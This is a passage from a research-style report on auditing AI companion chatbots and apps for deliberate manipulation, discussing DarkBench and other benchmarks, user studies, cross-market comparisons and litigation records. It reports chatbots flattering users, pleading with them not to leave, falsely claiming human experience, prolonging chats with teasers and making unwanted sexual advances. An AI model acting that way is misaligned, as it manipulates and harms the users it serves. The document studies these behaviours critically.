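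These results make it harder to infer intent from the audit. The replies that look most sinister, the grabbed arm and the claim of neglect, are also the most likely to drive customers away. A competent company that wanted to keep its customers would avoid them and use hints, which prolonged conversations the most without making people any keener to quit. Yet hints made up only 16 per cent of the manipulative replies. This mix looks more like the output of models imitating melodramatic fiction than the choice of a team that had tested its goodbyes, although a company that cared only about session length might tolerate it. Participants in the second experiment were also rating an app they had never used, so their stated intentions may not match what real customers do.

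ChatGPT's teasing offers at the end of its answers resemble the effective tactic. They are polite, so they look less suspicious than a grabbed arm, but they may be better evidence of an interest in retention. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive manipulative intent, so a company that wants to use such hints has a reason to keep them subtle.

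### DarkBench and its successors

A goodbye test covers one moment in one kind of product. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure dark patterns across chatbots in general. They used 660 prompts, some written by hand and the rest generated by language models, to elicit six behaviours: bias towards the developer's own brand, user retention, sycophancy, human-like claims, harmful content, and "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text while rewording it). They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models and had three of those models grade all the replies.

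On average, the models showed the relevant dark pattern in 48 per cent of conversations, ranging from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. All of these models are now obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest, but other researchers still use the categories, and we can learn from the difficulties with them.

The prompts in the user retention category, for example, come from users who ask for friendship or emotional support. Graders looked for replies that foster a sense of friendship, not for attempts to keep people from leaving. The average rate was 77 per cent. But someone who has had a terrible day and asks for a friend has roughly asked for a warm reply, and a company with no interest in retention might well train a model to give one.

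Agreement between the human and model graders also varied by category. Three people labelled 1,680 of the conversations, and the grading models matched them closely on harmful content, with kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.90. On sneaking, the kappas were between 0.42 and 0.56. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels on sycophancy 89 per cent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27 because sycophancy was rare. It was also more lenient than the other two grading models about brand bias in Google's own models.

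Kran and colleagues' data do not establish their claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products. GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64 per cent of the relevant conversations and Mistral 7B in 1 per cent. OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to promote ChatGPT, or GPT-4 might have learned from the internet that ChatGPT was the best-known chatbot. Researchers could check whether other companies' models also recommended ChatGPT. If they did, GPT-4's bias would be weak evidence of OpenAI's intent.

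DarkBench found that models from the same company scored similarly, and suggests that this may reflect the company's values and attitude to safety. It mentions shared training data and technology as another possible explanation, and the scores fit both. DarkBench could not test the private system prompts of consumer products, so its results describe the models rather than apps like ChatGPT.

Its successors have moved towards longer conversations. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark from June, criticises existing safety tests for relying mainly on single exchanges. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) shows how much such tests can miss. It grades a chatbot's first reply against a particular requirement, but as a check the researchers continued the conversations for three more exchanges, with a small language model playing the user. Among conversations where the first reply met the requirement, 45.9 per cent contained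 a later violation, and the rate per reply rose from 25.6 per cent in the second exchange to 31.5 per cent in the fourth.

If those violations had been independent, more than 60 per cent of the conversations would have contained at least one. The actual figure is lower because the violations clustered in certain conversations. An auditor should therefore report how many conversations contained a violation as well as how many replies did.

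*Asking Forever* (2026) measures prolonged conversations more directly. After each reply, a grading model checks whether the chatbot has fully answered the original question. If not, the conversation continues with a simulated user, who either cooperates with requests for clarification or presses for a full answer. This method catches chatbots that keep asking questions instead of answering, but it would miss ChatGPT's teasers, which come after the answer is complete. An auditor could catch those by having the simulated user accept every offer, counting the extra exchanges, and asking people whether the additional material was worth having.

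*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026) examines manipulation that targets users' vulnerabilities. When the CDT report came out in May, Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies were exploiting emotionally vulnerable moments, for instance by showing people advertisements when they were most susceptible.

### How much users notice

The main part of the *AI Watchdog* experiment suggests that auditors cannot replace these tests by asking users, who would miss most dark patterns. Each of the 150 participants had two conversations with a total of 28 replies, and the chatbot was instructed to include a dark pattern in 10 of them. Participants could flag any reply by clicking an icon. Eighty per cent flagged none of the ten. Even the groups that had read definitions of the patterns beforehand flagged only about 10 per cent of these replies on average.

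Flattery was especially hard to spot. Participants flagged it 4 per cent of the time and followed the suggestion that came with it 77 per cent of the time. They flagged false claims of human experience more often, at 14 per cent, but still followed 73 per cent of the suggestions. Half of the participants who received no help chose a hotel the chatbot had praised, even though it cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative.

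Participants may have noticed more than they flagged, since they were busy with a task and clicking the icon was optional. But they later rated the presence of dark patterns slightly below the middle of the scale on average, so they were hardly alarmed. The two coders did much better partly because they were the study's lead authors, had a codebook and had no other task.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested a cartoon dog that barked when a separate model detected a dark pattern. When people could dismiss the warning without typing a response, they followed 54 per cent of the chatbot's suggestions, compared with 72 per cent in the group without help. They didn't flag significantly more replies. The detector was useful even though its labels differed from the script on about one reply in five. That error rate may be tolerable in a warning that users can ignore, but it is too high for an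 accusation against a company, so people would need to check the detector's results before an auditor used them as evidence.

The low flagging rate also affects what a company can be said to know. If few users notice flattery, few will complain about it, and the company may not learn of the problem unless it runs its own tests.

### Text that appears word by word

Many chatbots display their answers a few words at a time, as if someone were typing. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) lists appearing to "type" among the design choices that make chatbots seem social. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the immediate, visual presentation of replies may contribute to addictive use.

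Displaying a chatbot's answer gradually also has an ordinary technical explanation. A language model generates text one token at a time, each usually a word or part of a word, and needs the earlier tokens to generate the next. The company can send each token as soon as it is ready, which programmers call streaming, or make the user wait for the whole answer. Streaming lets people start reading sooner and stop a bad answer early. A company that wanted its chatbot to seem human would probably display text gradually, but so would one that only wanted it to feel fast, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the feature does little to distinguish between the two motives.

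An auditor can look for a delay that text generation doesn't explain. The simplest test is to record the screen and the network traffic at the same time. If the words appear as the data arrives, the app is probably streaming. If the whole answer has already reached the phone and the app still reveals it slowly, someone added an animation. A lag of a fraction of a second isn't suspicious, because apps often smooth uneven bursts of text to make them easier to read.

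This test can miss a delay that the company adds on its own servers, because the slowed text looks like ordinary streaming when it reaches the phone. The auditor can check for such a delay with a message that needs no generation, such as a welcome that is identical in every new account. If that message also appears word by word after a pause, the model's speed is not the reason. If the pace stays the same at busy and quiet times and after the company switches to a faster model, someone probably set it deliberately, though perhaps only to match how fast people read.

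The typing bubble is better evidence of an attempt to seem human. Some delay before a reply is unavoidable, but a spinning wheel or the word "loading" would be enough to show users that the app hasn't frozen. A designer who instead uses the three dots from messaging apps has picked a symbol that people associate with someone writing back.

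## Comparing versions, users and markets to rule out other causes

A designer might use the three-dot typing indicator to make a chatbot seem human, or might copy it from a messaging app without thinking about it. An auditor can't tell which from the indicator alone, and needs a second version of the product for which the two explanations predict different things. Companies often provide one, because they keep changing their products and treat teenagers, Europeans and paying customers differently from other users.

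### Six rival explanations

The table lists six common explanations other than a deliberate aim. For each, it gives one observation that would support the explanation and one that would count against it.

| Explanation | Supporting observation | Observation that points to a deliberate aim |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The feature appears only on some devices and goes away soon after someone reports it | The company fixes bugs that cost it money much faster |
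| Technical constraint | No comparable product avoids it | Another version from the same company avoids it at a similar cost |
| Copying a competitor | Even the pointless details match | The company altered the design, and the alterations favour the company |
| User demand | People keep the feature when keeping and refusing it are equally easy | The company hides the off switch, or gives the feature to people who never asked for it |
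| Legal compliance | The feature starts and stops where and when the law does | The company had it before any law required it, or has it where no law does |
| Neglect | Nobody has touched that part of the product for years | The company has redesigned the screen several times and kept the feature |

Counting a product's bugs to see whom they favour can mislead. Honest mistakes should hurt a company about as often as they help it, but staff notice a bug that loses money sooner than one that annoys users. After a year, most of the surviving bugs will favour the company even if nobody wanted them to. It is fairer to compare how long the company took to fix bugs that hurt it and bugs that helped it, counting from when someone reported them. Even then, a large gap shows what the company puts first, not that anyone planted the bugs.

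The explanation for a feature can change over time. The feature may begin as an error, remain through neglect, and later become something the company knowingly accepts.

### Before and after a change

Consider a hypothetical audit of a companion app whose maker rewrote the character's instructions in April. The auditor sends the character 500 goodbyes in March and another 500 in May, and counts how often it pleads with the user to stay. The auditor also runs the same test through the company's API, which doesn't use those instructions.

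| Where the auditor tested | What changed in April | Pleas in March | Pleas in May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | New instructions and a new model | 12% | 30% | +18 points |
| API | New model only | 10% | 26% | +16 points |

The company switched to a cheaper model in the same month that it introduced the new instructions, and pleading rose almost as much where the model was the only change. An auditor with only the first row would not see this and would probably blame the instructions. Subtracting one rise from the other, a method economists call difference in differences, leaves 2 percentage points for the instructions. With 500 goodbyes behind each percentage, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points either way, so the instructions may have had no effect.

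The subtraction assumes that the new model would have raised pleading equally in both places. That could be wrong, for instance if the model pleads more when playing a romantic character. The result weakens the claim that somebody wrote the pleading on purpose, but it doesn't clear the company, because someone chose the cheaper model and could have tested its goodbyes before release.

### Comparing accounts

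An auditor can make the next two comparisons on a single day, which avoids the problem of several things changing at once. In one, the auditor opens two accounts that differ only in the declared date of birth and follows the same script in both. If the younger account gets a plainer character, the company can build one, so the character adults get is not a technical necessity.

In late 2024, Character.AI limited romantic conversations for teenagers but gave users of every age a reminder after an hour of chat, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. The company evidently considered long sessions a concern for all users and romance a concern for teenagers. That position is reasonable, since adults may want romance and are entitled to it. But the company would find it hard to claim later that it had never considered how long adults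 spend on the app.

The other comparison is between free and paid accounts. A feature that exists only to sell subscriptions serves no purpose once the user has paid, so it should disappear then. If it remains just as strong, it probably has another cause. The auditor should check whether both accounts use the same model, because companies often save money by giving free users a smaller one.

Replika used to include erotic roleplay in its paid subscription. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of reviews of the app, found that some people took the character's advances as a trick to sell them the premium plan. One reviewer said the character had tried "to lure me into a $110 subscription" without even a greeting. But a model trained on flirtatious conversations could make advances to everyone, paying or not. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would set the relationship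 to "friend" in both free and paid accounts and count the advances in each. A much higher rate in the free accounts, with the advances leading up to the payment screen, would be good evidence that they were a sales tactic.

### One legal region against another

Google offers more protective settings in Europe than in most of the world. Its "smart features" use the content of people's Gmail, Chat and Meet to provide things like personalised suggestions. In 2025, Google added its AI model, Gemini, to the smart features in Gmail. Smart features are on by default for both organisations and individual users, except in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Japan, Switzerland and the UK. When the features are on, Google may use people's data to improve them.

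The European default rules out a technical need to have the features on, since the product works with them off. Legal compliance is the most likely reason for that default. Google writes in an older help page, *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, that the controls "help support compliance requirements". But compliance explains only why the features are off by default in Europe. Nothing requires Google to turn them on by default in the United States, so that default is Google's own choice.

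Google could defend that choice by saying that most people want the features. Europeans have to turn them on, so the share who do so when Google asks is a way to test that claim. If most accept, the American default roughly matches what people want. If only a few do, Google is probably collecting data from many Americans who would have refused. The comparison is imperfect because Europeans may care more about privacy. Google has the figures, and an investigator with legal powers could ask for them.

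A regional default is worth testing as well as reading about. Brinkmann (2025), in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, reported finding smart features enabled in one account despite Google's stated regional exceptions. That could be an error, a breach of Google's policy, or a choice the owner had forgotten, because Google used to ask users in these regions to decide in a pop-up. An auditor can rule out a forgotten choice by opening a new account, with a local address and phone number in case the company uses more than the internet connection to determine location.

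### Replika removes erotic roleplay and brings some of it back

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Characters that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) reported that chief executive Eugenia Kuyda said the app no longer allowed adult content.

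The order covered only Italy, but the removal also applied elsewhere, so compliance with that order can't be the whole explanation. Replika may have expected other regulators to follow, or found it cheaper to run one version. Kuyda's own explanation was safety, and The Decoder quotes her as saying that the company didn't yet see how to make an unfiltered app "really safe for everyone".

Many users were devastated, including some who considered themselves married to their characters. In late March, Kuyda announced that users who had joined before 1 February, but not those who joined later, could switch back to the old version, according to Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*.

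User demand changed what the company did. If Replika had only wanted to make as much money as possible from erotic chat, it would probably have restored the feature for new customers too, since they would also have paid. But sympathy for existing users and a wish to keep them from cancelling would explain the exception made for them equally well. Replika's records of cancellations and refunds that March, and of who discussed them before the announcement, could help distinguish these motives.

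A company can also create the demand it later meets. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises a study by De Freitas and colleagues of the Replika update and the launch of GPT-5, based on 54,861 online posts and seven surveys of 1,452 people. It reports that after the updates people wrote more negatively, described the change as a loss and wanted the old version back. The Replika users had grown attached to a character that Replika had designed. Their distress is a strong reason not to remove such a feature overnight, but it is weak evidence that they wanted an erotic companion when they signed up.

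Replika users collected advertisements that they said had drawn them to the app with promises of sexual content. If the advertisements are genuine, the company was seeking customers who wanted erotic chat, not just responding to existing users. But Kuyda said users had persuaded the company to keep romance by explaining that it helped with loneliness. Both accounts could be true, so an investigator would want to know whether the advertisements or the feedback came first.

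Some users' demand for erotic chat doesn't explain why characters made sexual advances to users who didn't want them. The Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* reports that, before the company removed erotic chat, people complained that their characters were far too sexually aggressive. A company that was only responding to demand could have offered erotic chat to adults who asked for it and left everyone else alone.

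### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. It immediately limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to end the chats by 25 November, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Teenagers could still reread old chats and use characters in videos and stories.

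By then, the company was under legal and political pressure. Several families had sued it, and states had been investigating it since the first wrongful-death suit in 2024. California had passed a law on companion chatbots that month, and federal lawmakers had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. The company acknowledged in its announcement that it had "received questions from regulators" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

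Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, told TIME the next month that the timing had nothing to do with the lawsuits. He partly credited new research suggesting that chatbots might be unhealthy in the long term, and mentioned work by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy. Such research is a reason to worry about adults too, but Character.AI let adults keep chatting. Anand may well have been sincere, since it is reasonable to be more cautious with children when the evidence is thin. Still, the pressure better explains why the company acted that autumn and restricted only minors.

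Character.AI gave up teenagers' use of its main product, chat. Users spent far less time on the features that teenagers were allowed to keep. Anand told The Verge that fewer than 10 per cent of users declared an age under 18, and that the company couldn't yet tell the real number. A year later, a coalition of attorneys general counted 2.1 million American accounts with a declared age under 18, Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. In an interview in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, Anand said that earlier protections had already driven away much of this group and that he expected to lose more.

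Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its new chief executive, Colin Adams, described the business in a sworn declaration to the court. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports the figures, and the table compares them with earlier ones from SiliconANGLE, TIME and the same declaration.

| Measure | In 2025 | In the bankruptcy declaration |
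|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 million (October) | About 12 million a month |
| Average use per day | 70–80 minutes (November) | About 120 minutes |
| Monthly advertising revenue | About $0.5 million (July) | About $2.5 million (August 2026) |

Other changes at Character.AI could have moved these figures, so the first row doesn't prove that the ban did damage, and the other two don't prove that it was harmless. The company had begun showing advertisements in mid-2025. It added in-app purchases in early 2026 and cut costs by adapting openly available models instead of developing its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). 404 Media described users in revolt over advertisements, usage limits, stricter guardrails and a smaller choice of models. The two columns may also count users differently, and Adams did not specify whether the figures for users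 and minutes came from before or after the ban.

Monthly figures broken down by declared age would be much better evidence, because adults could serve as the comparison group. Even the bankruptcy can't be attributed to the ban. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company told the court that legal costs had contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

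The ban is strong evidence that Character.AI could have closed open-ended chat earlier to teenagers who gave their real age. It had run a separate version for them since 2024, so its software was already sorting accounts by declared age. Teenagers who lied about their age were harder to find. To identify them, the company introduced a model that guesses users' ages from the characters they talk to and other data, and it sent adults whom the model misjudged to an outside firm to prove their age. An investigator would need to know when such a system became practical before criticising the company for not having it in 2023.

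The ban is poor evidence of what Character.AI wanted beforehand. The company may have set out to hook teenagers and dropped them once the lawsuits outweighed the revenue, or it may have underestimated the danger and dropped them on learning more. It also had a new chief executive, Anand, who took over after Garcia sued. The company's conduct in the months before the ban is slightly better evidence, because it kept its earlier limits on teenagers after seeing that the limits drove them away. A company that cared only about keeping teenage users would have been reluctant to do that.

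Anand also told TIME that Character.AI would try to build "more compelling experiences" to replace chat, and that he expected to bring typed conversations back once the technology allowed. The company evidently still wanted teenagers as users, though that doesn't show it wanted them to depend on a character.

### What a later fix proves

On the day in October 2024 that Sewell Setzer's family sued, Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company was clearly able to make these changes, but they probably took longer than a day, so the timing doesn't show that it had wanted to allow such conversations. If engineers had been working on the changes for weeks, somebody at the company already knew of the problem, and the dates on their work would show since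 when.

A fix made after bad publicity is no evidence that anyone wanted the harm, because nearly every company would have a reason to make it. Suppose that after a front-page story, a company that had wanted a harmful effect would remove it 90 per cent of the time, and a company that had overlooked it would remove it 95 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.95, so the fix barely changes the odds that the company wanted the effect.

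A fix becomes useful evidence when an investigator can also show that the company already knew about the problem. If a manager read a report about the problem in January, and the company made the week-long repair only in October, after a lawsuit, then the company accepted the effect for most of that year. Without the report, the same repair shows only that the company could have acted sooner if it had known.

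How widely a company applies a fix and how long the fix lasts also matter. A company that changes the product only for the group in the news may be managing its reputation, though it may also have good reasons to treat that group differently. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general objected that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

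American courts are wary of this kind of evidence too. Under Rule 407, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a plaintiff in federal court can't prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defective design or the need for a warning by pointing to a later measure that would have made the injury less likely. The drafting committee reasoned that a repair isn't really an admission of fault, since people also make repairs after accidents that were nobody's fault. It also didn't want to discourage anyone from making things safer.

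The court may still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. Crushendo, a study site for law students, gives the example of a shop that puts down non-slip mats after a customer falls. The customer can't use the mats to prove negligence, but can cite them if the manager testifies that mats weren't feasible. If Character.AI told a jury that it couldn't have kept declared minors out of open-ended chat in 2024, a plaintiff could respond that it did so in 2025.

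The rule applies only to measures taken after the injury. If a company already protected its European users when an American was harmed, the rule would not exclude evidence of the European version. State courts have their own rules, and the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that California's does not cover strict product liability. The rule does not bind journalists and auditors, but the committee's first reason for it is just as sound when they interpret later repairs.

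## Checking the reading against internal documents

An investigator usually needs a company's internal records to learn what it knew before it fixed a feature. The records can also show who originally wanted the feature, which product testing rarely can. But records have weaknesses too, some of which come from how they reached the public.

### Four ways to get the records

Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it has no particular violation in mind. A state attorney general can subpoena documents while investigating whether a company has broken the state's consumer law. Both are compulsory process, meaning legal orders that force a company to hand over information. The agency that issues the order gets whole categories of records, including ones that make the company look good, but it may have to keep most of them confidential.

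During discovery in a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its executives under oath. The public mostly sees the pages that one side attached to a filing or showed to a jury. If the parties settle, as Garcia and Character Technologies did, the rest may never become public.

Leaks are faster and don't need a judge's permission. But the leaker chooses what to pass on, and a journalist has to establish that the documents are genuine, ideally by getting the company to confirm it.

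### The FTC's questions to seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how the companies make money from engagement with companion chatbots, and how they test and limit the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* requires companies to disclose much of what auditors otherwise have to guess. For every month since January 2022, each company has to give its revenue from companion products by source and age group. It also has to report the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of minutes per session and per day, so the FTC can see how long the heaviest users stay. Another question covers the system prompts behind the 25 most popular characters in each age group.

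Some of the questions separate purpose from effect. The FTC asks how each company planned to make chats longer or more frequent, and requests its investor presentations. It also asks which features the company designed to do this, and which ones did it or were likely to. For each safeguard a company considered or tested, the FTC asks whether the company adopted it and, if not, why. It also requests the job title of whoever approved each version, and details of any character designs the company chose to compete with other apps.

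An official at each company has to swear to the answers, which were due 45 days after the company received the FTC's order. However, the FTC reports confidential commercial information only in aggregated or anonymous form. A published study might therefore reveal that some companies rejected a safeguard, but not which ones.

The FTC does not appear to have published any results from its chatbot study by early December 2026. The FTC (2025) released staff findings on partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers about a year after ordering that study, but an earlier report on social media and video companies took from December 2020 to September 2024. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency has meanwhile begun looking at AI companies for other reasons. Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the chatbot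 study.

### The states' subpoena to OpenAI

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The states' requests included records on advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors and seniors, deep learning models, sycophancy, and company policies, according to a Wall Street Journal list quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026).

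It makes sense to ask about retention and sycophancy together. If OpenAI compared a more flattering model with a less flattering one, the records could show whether people came back more often to the more flattering model and whether that decided which one shipped. OpenAI staff have described how the company came to release its flattering April 2025 update, but a subpoena can obtain the test results themselves.

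OpenAI said it took the states' concerns seriously and would respond constructively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). The states do not appear to have published any findings as of early December, so the subpoena is so far evidence only of what they suspect.

### How to grade a document

Suppose an investigator obtains four documents about the companion app whose characters plead with users who try to leave. The table grades each document by who wrote it, when, how close it was to the decision, and what context is missing.

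| Document | Author and date | Closeness to the decision | Missing context | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch approval: "Ship it, sessions are 8% longer" | Head of product, the day before launch | It is the decision | The other test results | Purpose |
| Slide on how characters could "win back leavers" | Growth analyst, eight months before launch | A proposal | Whether anyone with authority agreed | The analyst's aim |
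| Chat message: "We're holding people hostage" | Engineer, a year after launch | None | Whether it was a joke, and who replied | The engineer's knowledge |
| Answers prepared for reporters | Press office, the day after a critical article | None | Earlier drafts | What the company wanted people to believe |

The chat message is weak evidence about why the company built the feature, even though it is the document most likely to make the news. The engineer may have had no part in the decision and may be guessing at the motive. The launch approval email is less newsworthy but much more useful. It still doesn't prove that the head of product wanted longer sessions above all, because the email might have gone on to discuss how much users liked the new characters.

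When a legal complaint quotes an internal document, the investigator should ask for the whole thread, any attachments and the final decision, because the lawyers read thousands of pages and quoted the worst. An auditor who publishes only the ten most suspicious design choices makes the same kind of selection.

If a company's records contain no discussion of a harmful effect, employees may not have noticed it, or they may have discussed it somewhere that left no trace. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats relevant to a lawsuit by the games company Epic. Many of those chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting.

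### Amazon Prime's cancellation process

In January 2021 the Norwegian Consumer Council published *You Can Log Out, but You Can Never Leave*, which described the steps for cancelling an Amazon Prime membership. The council found repeated warnings and confusing choices, and concluded that Amazon was manipulating people into staying. The screens alone could also be read more charitably, because some members forget what they are paying for and might be glad of a reminder.

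The first check on this reading came in March 2022, when Business Insider reported from leaked documents that Amazon had named its cancellation process Iliad, and that cancellations fell by 14 per cent at one point in 2017 after its launch. The name suggests that somebody knew the process was long, but it may have been one employee's joke. The fall in cancellations is better evidence of what Amazon knew, though the pages could have either obstructed people or persuaded them to stay. Checking how many of those who gave up came back later to cancel would help show which.

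The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that its leaders had slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier, because the changes would have hurt the company's finances. If that is right, Amazon kept the obstacles to protect revenue. The FTC later publicised two employee comments, which called "subscription driving" "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". The allegation matters more than these comments, which concern how people joined Prime, not how they left, and so don't directly confirm what the Norwegian auditors found.

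Comparing markets fills part of the gap. In July 2022 Amazon agreed with the European Commission to let European members cancel in two clicks. The FTC said that Amazon kept the six-click version in the United States until about April 2023, so for about nine months Americans used a harder process than the one Amazon already offered in Europe.

In September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. This ruling, too, concerned how people signed up. Shortly after the trial began, the two sides settled for $2.5 billion, with $1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. It did not admit wrongdoing, and said that the company and its executives had always followed the law. The records support the Norwegian reading, but no jury decided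 whether Amazon had intended to trap its members.

### TikTok's time limit

In March 2023 TikTok set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users aged 13 to 17, who could enter a passcode to continue. An outsider might have suspected that a limit so easy to bypass would achieve nothing, but a company could have good reasons to let a 17-year-old decide whether to continue.

TikTok's internal test results became public through faulty redactions in a lawsuit. Kentucky was one of more than a dozen jurisdictions that sued the company in October 2024, and reporters at Kentucky Public Radio found they could copy and read the blacked-out parts of its complaint. NPR then published the details. In TikTok's tests, the tool cut teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a reduction of 1.4 per cent.

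TikTok's measure of success is better evidence of its intent than the tool's small effect, because sincere safety features often fail too. According to the complaint, the company judged the tool by whether it improved public trust through media coverage, not by whether teenagers spent less time on the app. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee wrote that the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention.

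By Bratman's test, a team that wanted teenagers to spend less time on TikTok would have seen those 90 seconds as a failure and tried something else. Kentucky alleges that TikTok did not revisit the problem. The tool was apparently a gesture, and TikTok knew from testing it how little it did.

TikTok objected that the complaint used misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context, and it criticised NPR for publishing material under seal. The objection about context is somewhat persuasive for the project manager's remark, which might have gone on to mention giving users more control. Context seems less likely to justify using press coverage to measure a time limit's success.

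### Instagram and YouTube on trial

Outside critics had long argued that Instagram and YouTube built infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications to hold people's attention. A Los Angeles jury saw internal records on why the companies built these features in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old who said using both apps compulsively as a child had harmed her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before trial.

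The jurors saw a Meta document with the sentence "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another memo stated that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and measured whether they returned, but they don't show why anyone chose infinite scroll.

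For YouTube, Kaley's lawyers used a "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of reaching a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. This was a very explicit optimisation target, and the investor John Doerr had already described it in *Measure What Matters* (2018), which includes YouTube's own account of the project. Watch time was evidently the main target, but YouTube did not always put it first. By its own account, it stopped recommending some trashy videos and kept to the decision even though viewing time at first fell by half a per cent.

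Mark Zuckerberg testified that Meta doesn't design its apps to maximise time spent. Meta's lawyer argued that the company had tried to improve safety and had not meant to harm users. Google's lawyer pointed to features such as parental controls and limits on notifications. Both companies blamed Kaley's difficulties mainly on her home life.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) gives the votes and damages:

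| Question | Vote or amount |
|---|---|
| Negligent design, foreseeability and harm | 10–2 |
| Damages and how to divide them | 9–3 |
| Compensatory damages | $3 million, 70% from Meta and 30% from Google |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million from Meta and $0.9 million from Google |

The vote on damages met the minimum California requires in a civil case, which is nine of twelve jurors. To award punitive damages, the jury also found that both companies had acted with malice, which in California can mean consciously disregarding people's safety. That finding concerns what the companies knew and accepted, and doesn't mean that anyone at Meta or YouTube wanted children to suffer.

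In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that YouTube used features that "would maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction". Kuhl also found enough evidence that Meta had consciously disregarded the safety of minors, according to a passage quoted in *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm on Kaley's side. A judge reviewing a verdict this way asks whether the evidence could support it, so the ruling is not a second, independent judgment of what the companies wanted. Both companies appealed in July, as Huamani (2026) reported in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*.

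More of Meta's records were due to come out at a federal trial in Oakland that August. Lawyers for the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that prompted teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it in public when very few teenagers used it, according to *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (Ruwitch, 2026). This sounds much like the case of TikTok's time limit, but the jury never ruled on the accusation. In the trial's second week, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta settled with 47 states for about $17 billion. It denied the allegations. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026).

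The settlement ended one source of records but created another by requiring Meta to accept an independent auditor with broad access to its information and the right to talk to the attorneys general. The auditor could compare a safety feature with its test results while people are still using it, instead of years later.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on hundreds of test conversations, which showed that Meta's chatbots would discuss sex, even with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02 per cent of its chatbots' replies to under-18s over 30 days. The number of children affected depends on how many replies the chatbots were sending. It was hard to tell from the outside whether Meta had allowed this behaviour or had failed to train it out of the model.

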